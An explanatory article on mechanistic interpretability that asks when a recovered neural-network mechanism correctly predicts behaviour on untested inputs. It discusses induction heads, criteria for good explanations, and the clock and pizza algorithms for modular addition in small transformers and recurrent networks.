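# Cases where a known neural network mechanism correctly predicted behavior on untested inputs

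## What counts as predicting untested behavior from a mechanism

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. Training sets millions or billions of numerical weights, but nobody writes down the procedure those weights carry out. Researchers have to recover it afterwards, much as a programmer might work out what a compiled program does without its source code. They usually do this by studying the network on familiar inputs. If the recovered procedure is right, researchers should also be able to use it to predict what the network does on inputs nobody has tried, and they have checked this in a number of cases.

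*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) identified components in very small language models, called induction heads, that search the earlier text for the current word and promote whatever word followed it last time. This rule doesn't depend on meaning or grammar, so a model that uses it should copy nonsense as well. Given a random string of words and then the start of the same string again, the model should continue the string. This counts as a prediction because the expected output follows from the rule alone, without testing the model on nonsense, and because the model might have failed. A model that had only learned which words tend to go together would have no basis for continuing a random string.

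*Reintroducing Prediction to Explanation*, a philosophy preprint, ties prediction to what the predictor knows, which makes the date of the event less important. A researcher can still predict a model's answer after it has been logged, provided they have not seen it. An *untested input* is therefore one on which the people making the prediction had not yet observed the behavior.

### The parts of a transformer

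Much of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer works on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words in ordinary text and can be numbers or game moves in a toy setting. It looks each token up in a learned table and gets back an *embedding*, a long list of numbers. From then on every position in the sequence has its own running list of numbers, the residual stream, and each layer adds something to it. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) writes the update at position *i* in layer *l* as

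*h*(*i*, *l*) = *h*(*i*, *l* − 1) + *a*(*i*, *l*) + *f*(*i*, *l*),

where *h* is the running list, *a* is what the attention heads add and *f* is what the feed-forward layer adds.

An *attention head* moves information from earlier positions to later ones. Elhage and colleagues stress that which positions a head reads from is separable from what information it moves, so a researcher can describe each without the other. The *feed-forward layer*, or MLP, works on each position separately and transforms the information already there. Elhage and colleagues left these layers out of most of their models and said they had much less success understanding them, which is probably one reason so many well-known mechanisms consist mainly of attention heads. At the end, the model converts the final list of numbers into *logits*, one score for each possible next token, which the softmax formula turns into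 probabilities. Because every component only adds to the stream, a researcher can estimate how much a single head directly raised or lowered a given token's logit.

A *mechanism* here is the internal computation a network uses to turn a class of inputs into outputs, described well enough that a person could run it by hand or replace it with a formula. The *circuit* is the set of attention heads, neurons and connections between them that carries out the mechanism.

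To find either, researchers work with activations, the intermediate numbers that a network produces on a given input. A *probe* is a small classifier trained to read some quantity off the activations. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), early probing studies tested whether a layer's activations contained information such as syntactic categories or sentence length. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. *Ablation* removes or neutralizes a component to see what the network does without it. It is a special case of *causal intervention*, in which the researcher changes activations and checks whether the output changes as the proposed mechanism implies. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which researchers save the activations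 from "the capital of Italy is", patch some of them into a run on "the capital of France is", and check whether the answer changes from Paris to Rome. If it does, the patched component carries the difference between the two countries. The experiment does not test what the prompts have in common, such as the fact that the answer is a city.

### New inputs

The new inputs that differ least from the training data are *held-out* ones, which the developers drew from the same source but left out of training. An *out-of-distribution* input is of a kind that was rare or absent in the training data, such as a random string for a model trained on ordinary prose. Even an unusual input does little to distinguish between explanations if they all predict the same output, so the best test is an input *designed so that rival explanations predict different outputs*.

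*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from translation. "The doctor" has no gender in English, but Spanish requires one. In the example, every doctor in the training data is a man and every man is a doctor, and activity in one of the model's neurons leads to the masculine *el*. The neuron could detect doctors, in which case the model infers gender from profession, which is the bias one might worry about. Or it could detect men, in which case the model expresses a gender it has picked up from the sentence. Every training sentence fits both readings, as would a million held-out sentences from the same source, but a single sentence about a female doctor would distinguish them.

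Untested inputs can be ordinary ones. The Alignment Forum post *Using mechanistic interpretability to find in distribution …* describes small models, trained on sequences of letters, in which several heads attend to the last few letters and suppress them. Some valid sequences, such as AABBCC, require the same letter twice in a row, so the suppression should increase the loss, a measure of error, on those sequences. Loss on sequences with repeated letters was 2.31 in both models, compared with 1.24 on random test sequences for the one-layer model and 1.40 for the two-layer model. The average loss on random sequences alone would not have revealed this weakness.

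### How much the predictor has already seen

In the strictest kind of prediction, the researcher derives the expected output from the mechanism and the input alone, and writes it down before running the model. The nonsense-copying prediction is an example.

Sometimes the researcher instead runs the model on the new input, reads the activations partway through, and forecasts the output from them. This can be useful, since a monitor might stop a bad answer before it appears. But by then the network has already done part of the computation, and by the last layer it has done nearly all of it, so there is little left to predict.

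Other predictions are about an altered model, for example that copying will stop if a particular head is ablated. Such predictions test whether a component has the role the researcher assigned to it, and Sharkey and colleagues list them among the ways to validate a description of a component. But the inputs may be familiar, and an altered network can behave oddly because it enters states that never arise in normal use. A successful prediction about an altered model therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the researcher can predict how the intact model will behave on new inputs, which Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) propose as a goal in its own right in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*

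### Why a predicted error usually counts for more

When a model does a task well, correctly predicting that it will get the next hundred examples right is very weak evidence that a researcher understands how it does the task. Anyone who had seen the model's test score would have predicted the same without knowing the mechanism.

In a hypothetical example, a network reads two four-digit numbers and names the larger, and it is right on about 99% of random pairs. A researcher inspects the network and concludes that it compares only the first three digits and, if those match, names whichever number came first. The rival hypothesis is that it compares the whole numbers but occasionally makes a mistake. The three-digit hypothesis includes a 5% margin for noise on pairs whose first three digits match.

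| Pair shown | If the network reads three digits | If it compares whole numbers | Effect on the odds of the three-digit hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,731 and 6,208 | right 99% of the time | right 99% of the time | none |
| 4,731 and 4,738 | wrong 95% of the time | wrong 1% of the time | a wrong answer multiplies them by 95; a right answer divides them by about 20 |
| 4,738 and 4,731 | right 95% of the time | right 99% of the time | almost none after a right answer |

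If colleagues start at 20 to 1 against the three-digit hypothesis, a thousand right answers on pairs like the one in the top row leave those odds unchanged. A single wrong answer on 4,731 and 4,738 moves them to nearly 5 to 1 in favor. The researcher took a real risk with this test, because a right answer would have moved the odds to about 400 to 1 against.

A stronger rival explanation is that the network is unreliable on numbers that lie close together and gets half of them wrong. Against this rival, one error multiplies the odds in favor of the three-digit rule by only 95/50, or 1.9. But the rule also predicts which close pairs the network will get wrong, namely those with the larger number second. If the network gets all ten of ten such pairs wrong, that multiplies the odds by 1.9 to the tenth power, about 613. Predicting only that the network will fail on hard inputs is nearly as weak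 as predicting that it will keep working. A predicted error is strong evidence when the mechanism specifies which inputs produce it, and stronger still when it also specifies the wrong answer.

A *discriminating prediction* is one that follows from the proposed mechanism but not from rival explanations, including "the model just gets it right". A prediction that the model will succeed can qualify. For example, predicting that a model will copy random words counts against the rival explanation that it knows only common word pairs, because that explanation implies it will fail.

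The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes how philosophers of science reached much the same view by a different route. Karl Popper wanted confirmations to count only when they came from risky predictions. Alan Musgrave proposed that a consequence of a theory is novel if the best available competing theory does not share it. Philosophers disagree more about whether it also matters that the prediction came before the evidence. John Stuart Mill thought successful predictions impressed mainly the ignorant, and John Maynard Keynes called the special virtue of prediction imaginary, because evidence bears on a hypothesis in the same way whichever came first. Patrick Maher's coin-flip example suggests that the order does matter. One person sees 99 flips, recites them and predicts the hundredth, while another predicts all hundred in advance and gets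 the first 99 right. Most people would trust the second person's hundredth prediction far more, presumably because the record suggests a reliable method.

In interpretability, it matters whether a prediction comes before the result, even if Keynes may be right that the order is irrelevant in principle. A description of a circuit has many adjustable parts, such as which heads to include and how strong an effect must be to count, and a researcher who has seen the result can adjust them without noticing. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), a study of small transformers, recommends fixing numerical thresholds before the analysis, so that a claim that misses its threshold has plainly failed and nobody can narrow it afterwards to fit the results.

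### Prediction as the standard for explanations

Sharkey and colleagues include prediction in their definition of the field. They say understanding a network's decision-making means being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behavior, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal. They also complain that interpretability researchers have commonly mistaken hypotheses for conclusions.

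Lee and colleagues therefore require an interpretability claim to be falsifiable, meaning that some test or intervention could prove it wrong; reproducible, meaning that the same mechanism appears across runs and survives small disturbances; and predictive. In machine learning, a "prediction" is any output a model produces, but they use the word in its scientific sense, a testable expectation about what should happen under stated conditions. In the doctor example, both readings of the neuron can be falsifiable and reproducible, and only their different predictions outside the training data determine which one justifies an intervention.

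They grade four families of methods against these standards, and none passes all three. Attention maps fail all of them. Probes pass on reproducibility and get a "maybe" on falsifiability and prediction. Sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into a large dictionary of rarely active features, fail on reproducibility. Concept bottleneck models, which route an answer through concepts that experts have labeled, pass on falsifiability but fail on prediction. These grades are a position paper's judgments about methods in general, and a specific mechanism worked out in one network can do better than the methods that helped uncover it.

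Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, begin with two research groups that proposed contradictory mechanisms for how the same model does the same algorithmic task. To choose between such explanations, they list "explanatory virtues" from the philosophy of science and define most of them mathematically. *Accuracy* is the probability that the explanation assigns to the data it was built on. *Fruitfulness* is the probability it assigns to data that nobody had when it was devised. *Precision* is the expected log-probability of the data if the explanation is true, and it is high when the explanation puts most of the probability on a few outcomes. (In the invented example, "shaky on close numbers" is less precise than the three-digit rule.) An explanation is *hard to vary* when no small edit would improve its score, measured as its fit minus a penalty for complexity.

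One of their examples shows why accuracy is not enough. A list of every multiplication and addition a network performs on one input is a flawless account of that output, but it is useless for any other input. Predicting the output for a new input would require running the network again, which a mechanism is supposed to make unnecessary. Their rubric gives the top mark for fruitfulness only when an explanation has to predict new phenomena even on adversarially chosen test data, and a middling mark when the new data come from the same distribution as the old.

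No agreed score exists for predictions of this kind, but four questions mostly distinguish a strong case from a weak one.

1. What did the researchers know about the mechanism? A formula that reproduces the network's outputs supports far more than a probe that finds some quantity among the activations.
2. What followed from it for new inputs? The step from mechanism to expected output should be one that a reader can retrace, with no room to adjust it once the answer is in.
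3. What did they test? The inputs may have been held-out, out-of-distribution or designed to split the rivals, and the researchers may have committed themselves before running the model, read its activations first, or altered it.
4. What would a rival have predicted? The rival is often humble: the test score, the guess that hard inputs go badly, or simply asking the model. *Pando* (2026) warns that evaluations can credit interpretability with information that ordinary prompting would have brought out.

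## Modular addition by rotation around a circle

Modular addition is addition that wraps around at a fixed number, the way hours do on a clock. Modulo 113, the sum of 50 and 70 is 7, because 120 is 7 more than 113. The whole numbers from 0 to 112 form 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs, so researchers can run a network on every possible input. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of these pairs and tested it on the rest. The network received two numbers and an equals sign as tokens and had to output the sum modulo 113.

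The network soon got every training pair right but still did badly on the others, which means it had memorized its training data. Its accuracy on the held-out pairs rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data). Researchers call this delayed jump *grokking*. In these experiments it depended on limited data and on regularization, usually weight decay, which pushes the weights toward zero throughout training. Networks trained on 60% or more of the pairs generalized right away, and networks without regularization didn't grok.

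### Turning sums into rotations

Nanda and colleagues concluded that the trained network represents numbers as angles and adds them by rotation, a method others have nicknamed the clock algorithm. At frequency 14, each number's position on a dial with 113 evenly spaced marks is 14 times its value, wrapping around as needed. The number 50 is at mark 22, since 14 × 50 = 700, which is 22 more than six full turns. The number 70 is at mark 76. Adding the two rotations gives mark 98, which is the position of 7, the sum of 50 and 70 modulo 113. This works for every pair because a full turn leaves the position on the dial unchanged, just as adding 113 leaves a number unchanged modulo 113.

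A network has to work with sines and cosines because it has no angles to add, only lists of numbers that it can multiply and sum. It does this for two inputs *a* and *b* in four steps.

1. The embedding turns *a* into cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), and does the same for *b*. Here *w* = 2π*k*/113, and *k* is the frequency. The network does this at five key frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.
2. The attention heads and the feed-forward layer multiply these values together and combine the products using two identities from school trigonometry:
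   cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*)
   sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*)cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*)sin(*wb*)
3. For each candidate answer *c*, the output weights compute cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*))cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*))sin(*wc*). Since cos(*wc*) and sin(*wc*) are fixed numbers for any given *c*, this is just a weighted sum of the two results from step 2.
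4. The logit for *c* is the sum of these cosines over the five frequencies, each multiplied by its own coefficient.

The multiplication in step 2 is the hard part for a network built mostly from sums. An attention head can do some of it because it multiplies the information it moves by how strongly it attends, and both can depend on the inputs. Two of the four heads do this, each at a single frequency.

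If *c* is the right answer, then *a* + *b* − *c* is zero or a multiple of 113, and every cosine equals 1. One frequency would be enough in principle, since no wrong answer reaches exactly 1, but the margin would be tiny. For 50 + 70, where the right answer is 7, the wrong answer 15 sits one mark away at frequency 14 and scores 0.998. The other frequencies separate the two answers, as the following table shows with all five coefficients set to 1.

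| Frequency | Answer 7 (right) | Answer 8 (off by 1) | Answer 15 (off by 8) | Answer 23 (off by 16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.37 | −0.99 | 0.96 |
| 41 | 1 | −0.65 | 0.82 | 0.34 |
| 42 | 1 | −0.69 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.97 | −0.42 | −0.65 |
| Total, before rounding | 5 | −1.97 | 1.40 | 2.59 |

The highest-scoring wrong answers are now 23 and 104, which are off by 16 in opposite directions and tie with each other. The right answer's lead is now about 2.4, up from less than 0.002.

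An answer that is off by one scores far below an answer that is off by 16, whereas a network that estimated the approximate size of the sum would probably rank them the other way around. The exact ranking depends on the coefficients, which are not equal in the real network. Nanda and colleagues measured signals at frequencies 42 and 52 that were roughly one and a half times as strong as those at the other three. With coefficients in those proportions, and the right answer still scaled to 5, an answer that is off by one scores about −2.3 and an answer that is off by eight scores about 1.5. The highest-scoring wrong answers are then off by 22 instead of 16.

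### Evidence that the network works this way

The network produces about 1.44 million logits, one for each of the 113 possible answers to each of the 12,769 pairs. Nanda and colleagues fitted the formula in step 4 to these logits, adjusting only its five coefficients, and the formula explained 95% of their variance. When they replaced the network's logits with the formula's, the loss fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸.

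The researchers also checked the intermediate steps. The matrix from the feed-forward neurons to the logits consists almost entirely of ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each key frequency, with a remainder under 0.55% of the matrix's norm. Along those directions, the predicted sines and cosines of *w*(*a* + *b*) explained between 93% and 98% of the variance in the neurons' activity. Of the 512 neurons, 433 followed a simple combination of waves at a single frequency.

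Ablations showed that the network depends on these waves. Removing any one of the key frequencies from the logits raised the loss significantly, while removing everything except the key frequencies cut the loss by 70%. Keeping only the part of the neurons' activity outside the ten directions raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers the same probability.

Simplifying the network improves it, apparently because the parts that the formula leaves out, about 5% of the variance in the logits, interfere slightly with the right answer. The formula is therefore not a perfect copy of the network, or the loss would have stayed the same. It explains correct answers better than it explains the small irregularities in the network's confidence.

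Nanda and colleagues found the same method in every network that they trained with weight decay and that learned to generalize, including networks with two layers, networks trained on more of the data, and networks that added modulo 53 or 109. The frequencies differed from run to run, even when only the random starting weights changed, so a researcher who knows the general method still has to inspect each network to find its frequencies. The formula explained 99% of the variance in the logits of one network but only 64% in another, which used just two key frequencies.

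### Signs of the mechanism before accuracy rose

After identifying the finished network's key frequencies, Nanda and colleagues examined saved checkpoints from its training to see when the mechanism had developed, using two measures. *Restricted loss* is the error when only the key frequencies are kept in the logits, so it falls when the rotation method works on its own. *Excluded loss* is the error on the training pairs when the key frequencies are removed. It stays low as long as the network can rely on memorized answers, which are spread over many frequencies, and rises once the network depends on rotation.

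| Phase | Epochs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0 to 1,400 | high | falls | high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | starts to fall | rises | stays high |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | keeps falling | levels off | drops suddenly |

The rotation mechanism developed for thousands of epochs before test accuracy improved. Accuracy then rose suddenly during cleanup, when weight decay removed the memorized answers that had been interfering with the mechanism.

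Restricted loss would have shown during training that the network was about to generalize, but nobody could have computed it in this form then because the key frequencies came from the finished network. Nanda and colleagues mention a version of excluded loss that doesn't require knowing the key frequencies. It removes each of the 56 possible frequencies in turn and takes the largest resulting loss. They report that its curves look broadly similar, but say they had no way to predict when the network would suddenly generalize.

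Another reason for caution about restricted loss is that its calculation combines the network's outputs on all pairs, so correct answers memorized for training pairs can leak into the cleaned-up outputs for held-out pairs. Leakage alone probably doesn't explain the result, because restricted loss was still high at epoch 1,400, when the network had already memorized the training answers.

### How much of this was prediction

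The formula's answers match the network's on nearly all of the roughly 8,900 pairs left out of training. But Nanda and colleagues already knew the network's test accuracy, so this match is very weak evidence for the mechanism. They had also used activations and logits from all the pairs to work out the mechanism, so none of the pairs were untested by the time they had the formula.

The logits of the wrong answers are much better evidence. The rotation formula explained 95% of the variance in the real logits with only five adjustable coefficients for 1.44 million numbers, so overfitting can hardly account for the fit. Someone who knows only that the network gets sums right might guess that the correct answer has a high logit and all the others are equally low. That guess would explain only about 9% of the variance in logits that followed the formula exactly, with equal coefficients.

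Even here, the researchers chose the type of formula after seeing how the network behaved on every pair. A strict test would have hidden the outputs on the held-out pairs from them. They could have read the key frequencies from the weights, which requires no inputs, and estimated the five coefficients from the training pairs. Then, before running the network on each held-out pair, they could have written down which two wrong answers should score closest to the right one. A random guess would be correct less than once in a thousand tries, and knowing that the network almost always answers correctly would not improve those odds.

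Nanda and colleagues repeated their analysis on four more networks with different random starting weights. For each network, they identified three or four key frequencies from the output weights alone, then removed those frequencies from the logits. The loss rose from about 2 × 10⁻⁷ to between 6.5 and 11, worse than random guessing. Removing all the other frequencies instead improved each network's performance. There are 27,720 ways to choose three frequencies out of 56 and 367,290 ways to choose four, so someone who didn't know the mechanism would have had little chance of picking the right ones. However, this experiment tested predictions about altered networks, not about how intact networks handle new input pairs.

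### Reading the mechanism from a network that had only memorized

In *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, Swaroop (2026) derived answers to held-out pairs from the weights alone, at a point when the network's own accuracy on those pairs was 0%. The networks were simpler than a transformer, with one hidden layer and no attention, and learned to add modulo 97 from 30% of the pairs. Swaroop used a copy of each network saved when it first reached 99% accuracy on its training pairs.

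For each neuron, Swaroop extracted the main frequency and phases of its weights. The phases specify how far each wave is shifted. Swaroop then discarded everything else and built idealized networks from clean waves with those frequencies and phases. These networks got 85% of the held-out pairs right on average. The same procedure applied to random weights got only about 1 in 97 right, so the procedure itself was not supplying the correct answers. With more training, the real networks reached 99.98%.

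The reading used no outputs on held-out pairs, which makes it stricter than the original analysis. But it failed to predict what the network would do at that moment. The idealized version was right 85% of the time, while the real network was never right, because memorization still controlled its output even though the rotation mechanism was already present in the weights. The reading was much better at predicting the network's behavior after further training. However, anyone familiar with grokking could have made a more accurate prediction by guessing that the network would eventually get everything right.

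Swaroop also trained networks on data in which 30% of the labels were wrong. These networks never generalized, and their final accuracy on held-out pairs was 0.4%. Idealized versions built from the same weights scored 95.8%. Even if such a network had the correct frequencies and phases, using them alone to predict its answers would have failed on almost every held-out pair.

Some of the difference comes from the idealization, which gives every wave the same height and removes the biases (constants that the network adds to each neuron's input). When Swaroop kept the learned heights and biases, accuracy at the memorization stage fell to between 37% and 63%, depending on how many labels were wrong, compared with roughly 67% to 86% for the idealized version. As with a successful probe, finding a mechanism in the weights doesn't show that it controls the output. Nanda and colleagues used ablations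 to show that the mechanism did control the output in their finished networks.

Small differences in design can also change the details of the mechanism. Nanda and colleagues found smooth sine waves in their transformer's embedding, but the input weights in Swaroop's main networks were close to square waves, which jump between two levels. Those networks used the ReLU activation function, which replaces negative values with zero. Networks that used tanh instead got 99.6% of held-out pairs right, but the version that Swaroop's procedure recovered from them got only 0.8% right. The phases in the tanh networks followed a slightly different rule. Other networks trained on modular addition use a related method called the pizza algorithm, under which some inputs should be harder than others. The next section covers that method.

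### Recurrent networks and longer sums

A recurrent network reads its input one token at a time and carries a state from each step to the next. Rangamani (2025) trained one on addition modulo 113, again with 30% of the pairs, in *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks*. The network used the same method, at frequencies 6, 15, 20, 29, 47 and 54. At each frequency, the final state matched the expected combination of cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) and sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) with less than 2% error.

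Removing any single frequency left accuracy at 99.4% or higher. When Rangamani removed them one after another, accuracy stayed at 100% after two, then dropped to 87.3%, 28.3%, 6.2% and finally 0.885%, which is chance. This is probably because, under the formula, the right answer wins clearly when several frequencies remain, but with only one left, its margin over the nearest wrong answer is so small that slight noise can reverse the order. Rangamani's analysis also used all the pairs, however, so it confirms the mechanism in a different kind of network but isn't the strict test that the original study lacked.

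Not all recurrent networks learn rotation either. In *Phase codes emerge in recurrent neural networks optimized for modular arithmetic* (2023), networks trained on a simple modular arithmetic task sometimes encoded information in the timing of oscillations and sometimes solved the task in qualitatively different ways. What a network learns also depends on the operation. In *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024), Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues found that transformers used all frequencies about equally for modular multiplication, instead of the few they used for addition. They found no clear pattern for some more complicated polynomials.

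Mathematical work has made it easier to predict which mechanism a network will learn, without inspecting the trained network. Modular addition is an example of a *group*, a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them. The moves of a Rubik's Cube are another. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) proves that, for any finite group, training a certain kind of network leads each neuron to specialize in one of the group's basic wave-like patterns. *Sequential Group Composition* (Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) proves that two-layer networks starting from very small weights learn these patterns one at a time, in an order that depends on how the inputs are encoded.

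Marchetti and colleagues also consider sequences of more than two elements, which would allow a much harder test of the rotation mechanism. They show that a recurrent network can in principle combine a long sequence one element at a time. If a network trained only on pairs rotates its state by the right angle for each number, the same weights should be able to add three numbers, or thirty. A network that had learned a separate answer for each pair would probably fail. Longer sums are out of distribution, unlike the held-out pairs, so high test accuracy on pairs would give little indication of how well the network would add them.

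*Revisiting Bi-Linear State Transitions in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ebrahimi and Memisevic, 2025) proves that a recurrent network whose inputs only rotate its state can carry out modular addition step by step. The paper also studies parity, which asks whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones and is the same as addition modulo 2. A recurrent network learned parity perfectly from two training examples, with only the final layer, which reads out the answer, trained and all other weights left random and fixed. The researchers had built the right kind of update into this network, so they didn't have to discover it afterwards.

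## Modular addition networks whose weak inputs can be computed

Under the clock formula, the right answer gets the same logit for every pair of numbers, so no pair should be harder than any other. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found networks that add just as accurately but favor the right answer by a smaller margin on some pairs than on others. A network's frequencies determine which pairs have the smaller margins.

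Two one-layer transformers learned to add correctly modulo 59 after training on 80% of the 3,481 pairs of numbers. One had ordinary attention and appeared to use the clock algorithm. The other had constant attention, which gives both numbers the same weight whatever they are.

### Averaging instead of multiplying

The clock algorithm multiplies the sines and cosines of one number by those of the other. Constant attention can only add them, so the second network needs another method, which Zhong and colleagues call the pizza algorithm. This algorithm has four steps for each frequency *k*, where *w* = 2π*k*/59.

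1. The embedding places *a* and *b* on a circle, just as in the clock algorithm.
2. Attention averages the two points. Their midpoint is cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2) × (cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2), sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2)).
3. The feed-forward layer doubles the midpoint's angle. It can do this with absolute values, because |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| is always within 0.17 of cos 2*t*. The result is roughly |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × (cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)), sin(*w*(*a* + *b*))).
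4. The output weights compare this with each candidate answer *c*, which gets the logit |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)).

The midpoint's direction depends on the sum of the two numbers, and its distance from the center depends on their difference. The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum therefore lie on one line through the center. The points closest to that line form two opposite slices of the disc, hence the name. Doubling the angle merges the two slices, because the half turn between them becomes a full turn.

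The final formula is the clock's logit multiplied by |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)|. This factor is 1 when *a* and *b* are equal and close to 0 when they are on opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is then near the center. Zhong and colleagues prove that any symmetric weighted sum of the two numbers' sines and cosines contains the factor cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2). The weakness therefore comes from adding the embeddings before any nonlinear step, and later layers can't restore information that has nearly canceled out.

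The evidence for step 3 is less direct than for the others. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Zhong and colleagues checked the angle-doubling in their transformers by running every input through the layer rather than tracing its weights. They traced the weights in a related network without attention, where 44 neurons for one circle together closely approximated the doubled angle.

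### Sums that a single circle gets wrong

At frequency 17, the sums 30 + 4 and 24 + 10 should differ greatly in difficulty, even though both equal 34. On a dial with 59 marks, 30 is at mark 38 and 4 is at mark 9, almost exactly opposite, so their factor is 0.027. The numbers 24 and 10 are two marks apart, so their factor is 0.994. The factor is lowest when the two inputs differ by 26 or 33, which are the same difference taken in opposite directions around the circle.

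A small factor doesn't change which answer ranks first, because it shrinks the logits of all 59 candidates by the same proportion. But with one circle, the right answer's logit is always less than 0.006 above the nearest wrong one's. At a difference of 26 the gap falls to 0.00015, so a tiny error elsewhere in the network can reverse the order. The formula therefore predicts where errors should concentrate, but the number of errors depends on how noisy the network is.

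Zhong and colleagues tested this by *circle isolation*. They replaced the trained embeddings with a version that kept only one circle and left the rest of the network unchanged. The pizza network's accuracy dropped to zero at specific differences, while the clock network's accuracy didn't depend on the difference. With one circle, the pizza network got 32.8% of all pairs right. With three circles it got 91.4% right, compared with 100% for the clock network. (A footnote gives a higher figure, 99.7%, for the pizza network's three main circles.)

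Several circles help because they don't share the same weak differences. The pizza network's main frequencies were 17, 3 and 44, and the following table shows the factor for each. The last column shows the formula's logit for the right answer if all three circles have equal weight.

| Difference between the numbers | Frequency 17 | Frequency 3 | Frequency 44 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
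| 2 | 0.24 | 0.95 | 0.03 | 1.21 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 1.09 |
| 26 | 0.03 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.90 |
| 29 | 0.44 | 0.08 | 0.39 | 0.91 |

Based on the totals, the intact network should be least confident when the input numbers differ by 26 or 29, or by the same amounts in the other direction (33 or 30), even if it gets those sums right.

The network also had three extra circles, each with twice the frequency of a main circle, that seem to compensate for the main ones. At frequency 34, the troublesome numbers 30 and 4 are adjacent, at marks 17 and 18. On their own, the extra circles gave only 16.7% accuracy, and removing them from the finished network lowered accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the extra circles form early in training to cover the weak pairs, then lose most of their importance as weight decay prunes the network.

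### How well the test separates the two algorithms

Circle isolation could distinguish the pizza algorithm from other explanations. The clock algorithm implies that accuracy shouldn't depend on the difference between the inputs, and knowing that a network is damaged isn't enough to predict which pairs will fail. Still, Zhong and colleagues had already seen that the right answer's logit varied with the difference in the intact pizza network, and this was one of the clues that led them to the pizza algorithm. The algorithm added a way to calculate the weak differences for each circle from its frequency. The test also used an altered network, and the intact one answered these pairs correctly.

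In a second comparison, with one circle isolated, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the pizza network's logits, compared with about 75% for the clock formula. The clock formula fits this well despite being the wrong mechanism because the two formulas overlap heavily. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that terms from the clock formula explain 81% of the variance in logits generated artificially from the pizza formula, and the reverse is also true. A fit of around 80% is therefore little evidence for either formula. Nanda and colleagues' 95% fit for the clock formula is well above this level, so their main network is unlikely to use a pure pizza algorithm.

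The clock account's formula also didn't predict that, after circle isolation, the clock network's logits for the right answer would vary with the *sum* of the two numbers. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that the network computes the sum almost without noise, so that all pairs with the same sum end up at the same point, but that its final step is imperfect when only one circle remains. They proposed this explanation after seeing the result, so it would need a separate test.

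Researchers also dispute whether the clock network is really a clock. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined a clock network and a pizza network trained by Zhong and colleagues. They looked at the values entering the feed-forward neurons at a single frequency. In both networks, these values formed a filled disc, as expected if attention averages two points on a circle, whereas a clock should have produced only the rim. The neurons in both networks also responded most strongly when the two numbers were close together on the circle. After comparing hundreds of trained networks, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues concluded that the clock circuit is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally.

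Their evidence is mainly about what enters the neurons, whereas circle isolation measured the final answers. The two original networks did differ in their outputs. Zhong and colleagues divided the variation in the right answer's logit among pairs with the same difference by its overall variation. The ratio was 0.17 for the pizza network and 0.85 for the clock network, where a value near 1 means that the difference hardly matters. Both networks may therefore begin by averaging, while only the pizza network's output depends strongly on the difference. This measured dependence is more useful for predicting weak pairs than whether the algorithm is called a pizza or a clock.

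### Predicting the closest wrong answers

We can also use the same factor to work out which wrong answers should score highest. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) derives them for a network without attention that adds the embeddings of two numbers, *x* and *y*, and passes the sum through one layer of neurons. The paper replaces ReLU with squaring to simplify the mathematics. It also assumes that the neurons cover every frequency equally and that their phases spread evenly around the circle.

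Squaring turns the factor into cos²(*w*(*x* − *y*)/2). The useful part of the logit for a candidate answer *j* then splits into three waves:

cos²(*w*(*x* − *y*)/2) cos(*w*(*x* + *y* − *j*)) = ½cos(*w*(*x* + *y* − *j*)) + ¼cos(*w*(2*x* − *j*)) + ¼cos(*w*(2*y* − *j*))

When the network adds these waves over all frequencies, each one reinforces itself at one answer and largely cancels elsewhere. This produces a main peak at *x* + *y* and two false peaks, roughly half as high, at 2*x* and 2*y*. For 3 + 9 modulo 23, the right answer is 12 and the false peaks are at 6 and 18. On a scale where every other answer scores −1, the right answer scores 10.5 and the false peaks score 4.75. For 3 + 3, all three waves peak at 6, which scores 22, so adding a number to itself should be easiest.

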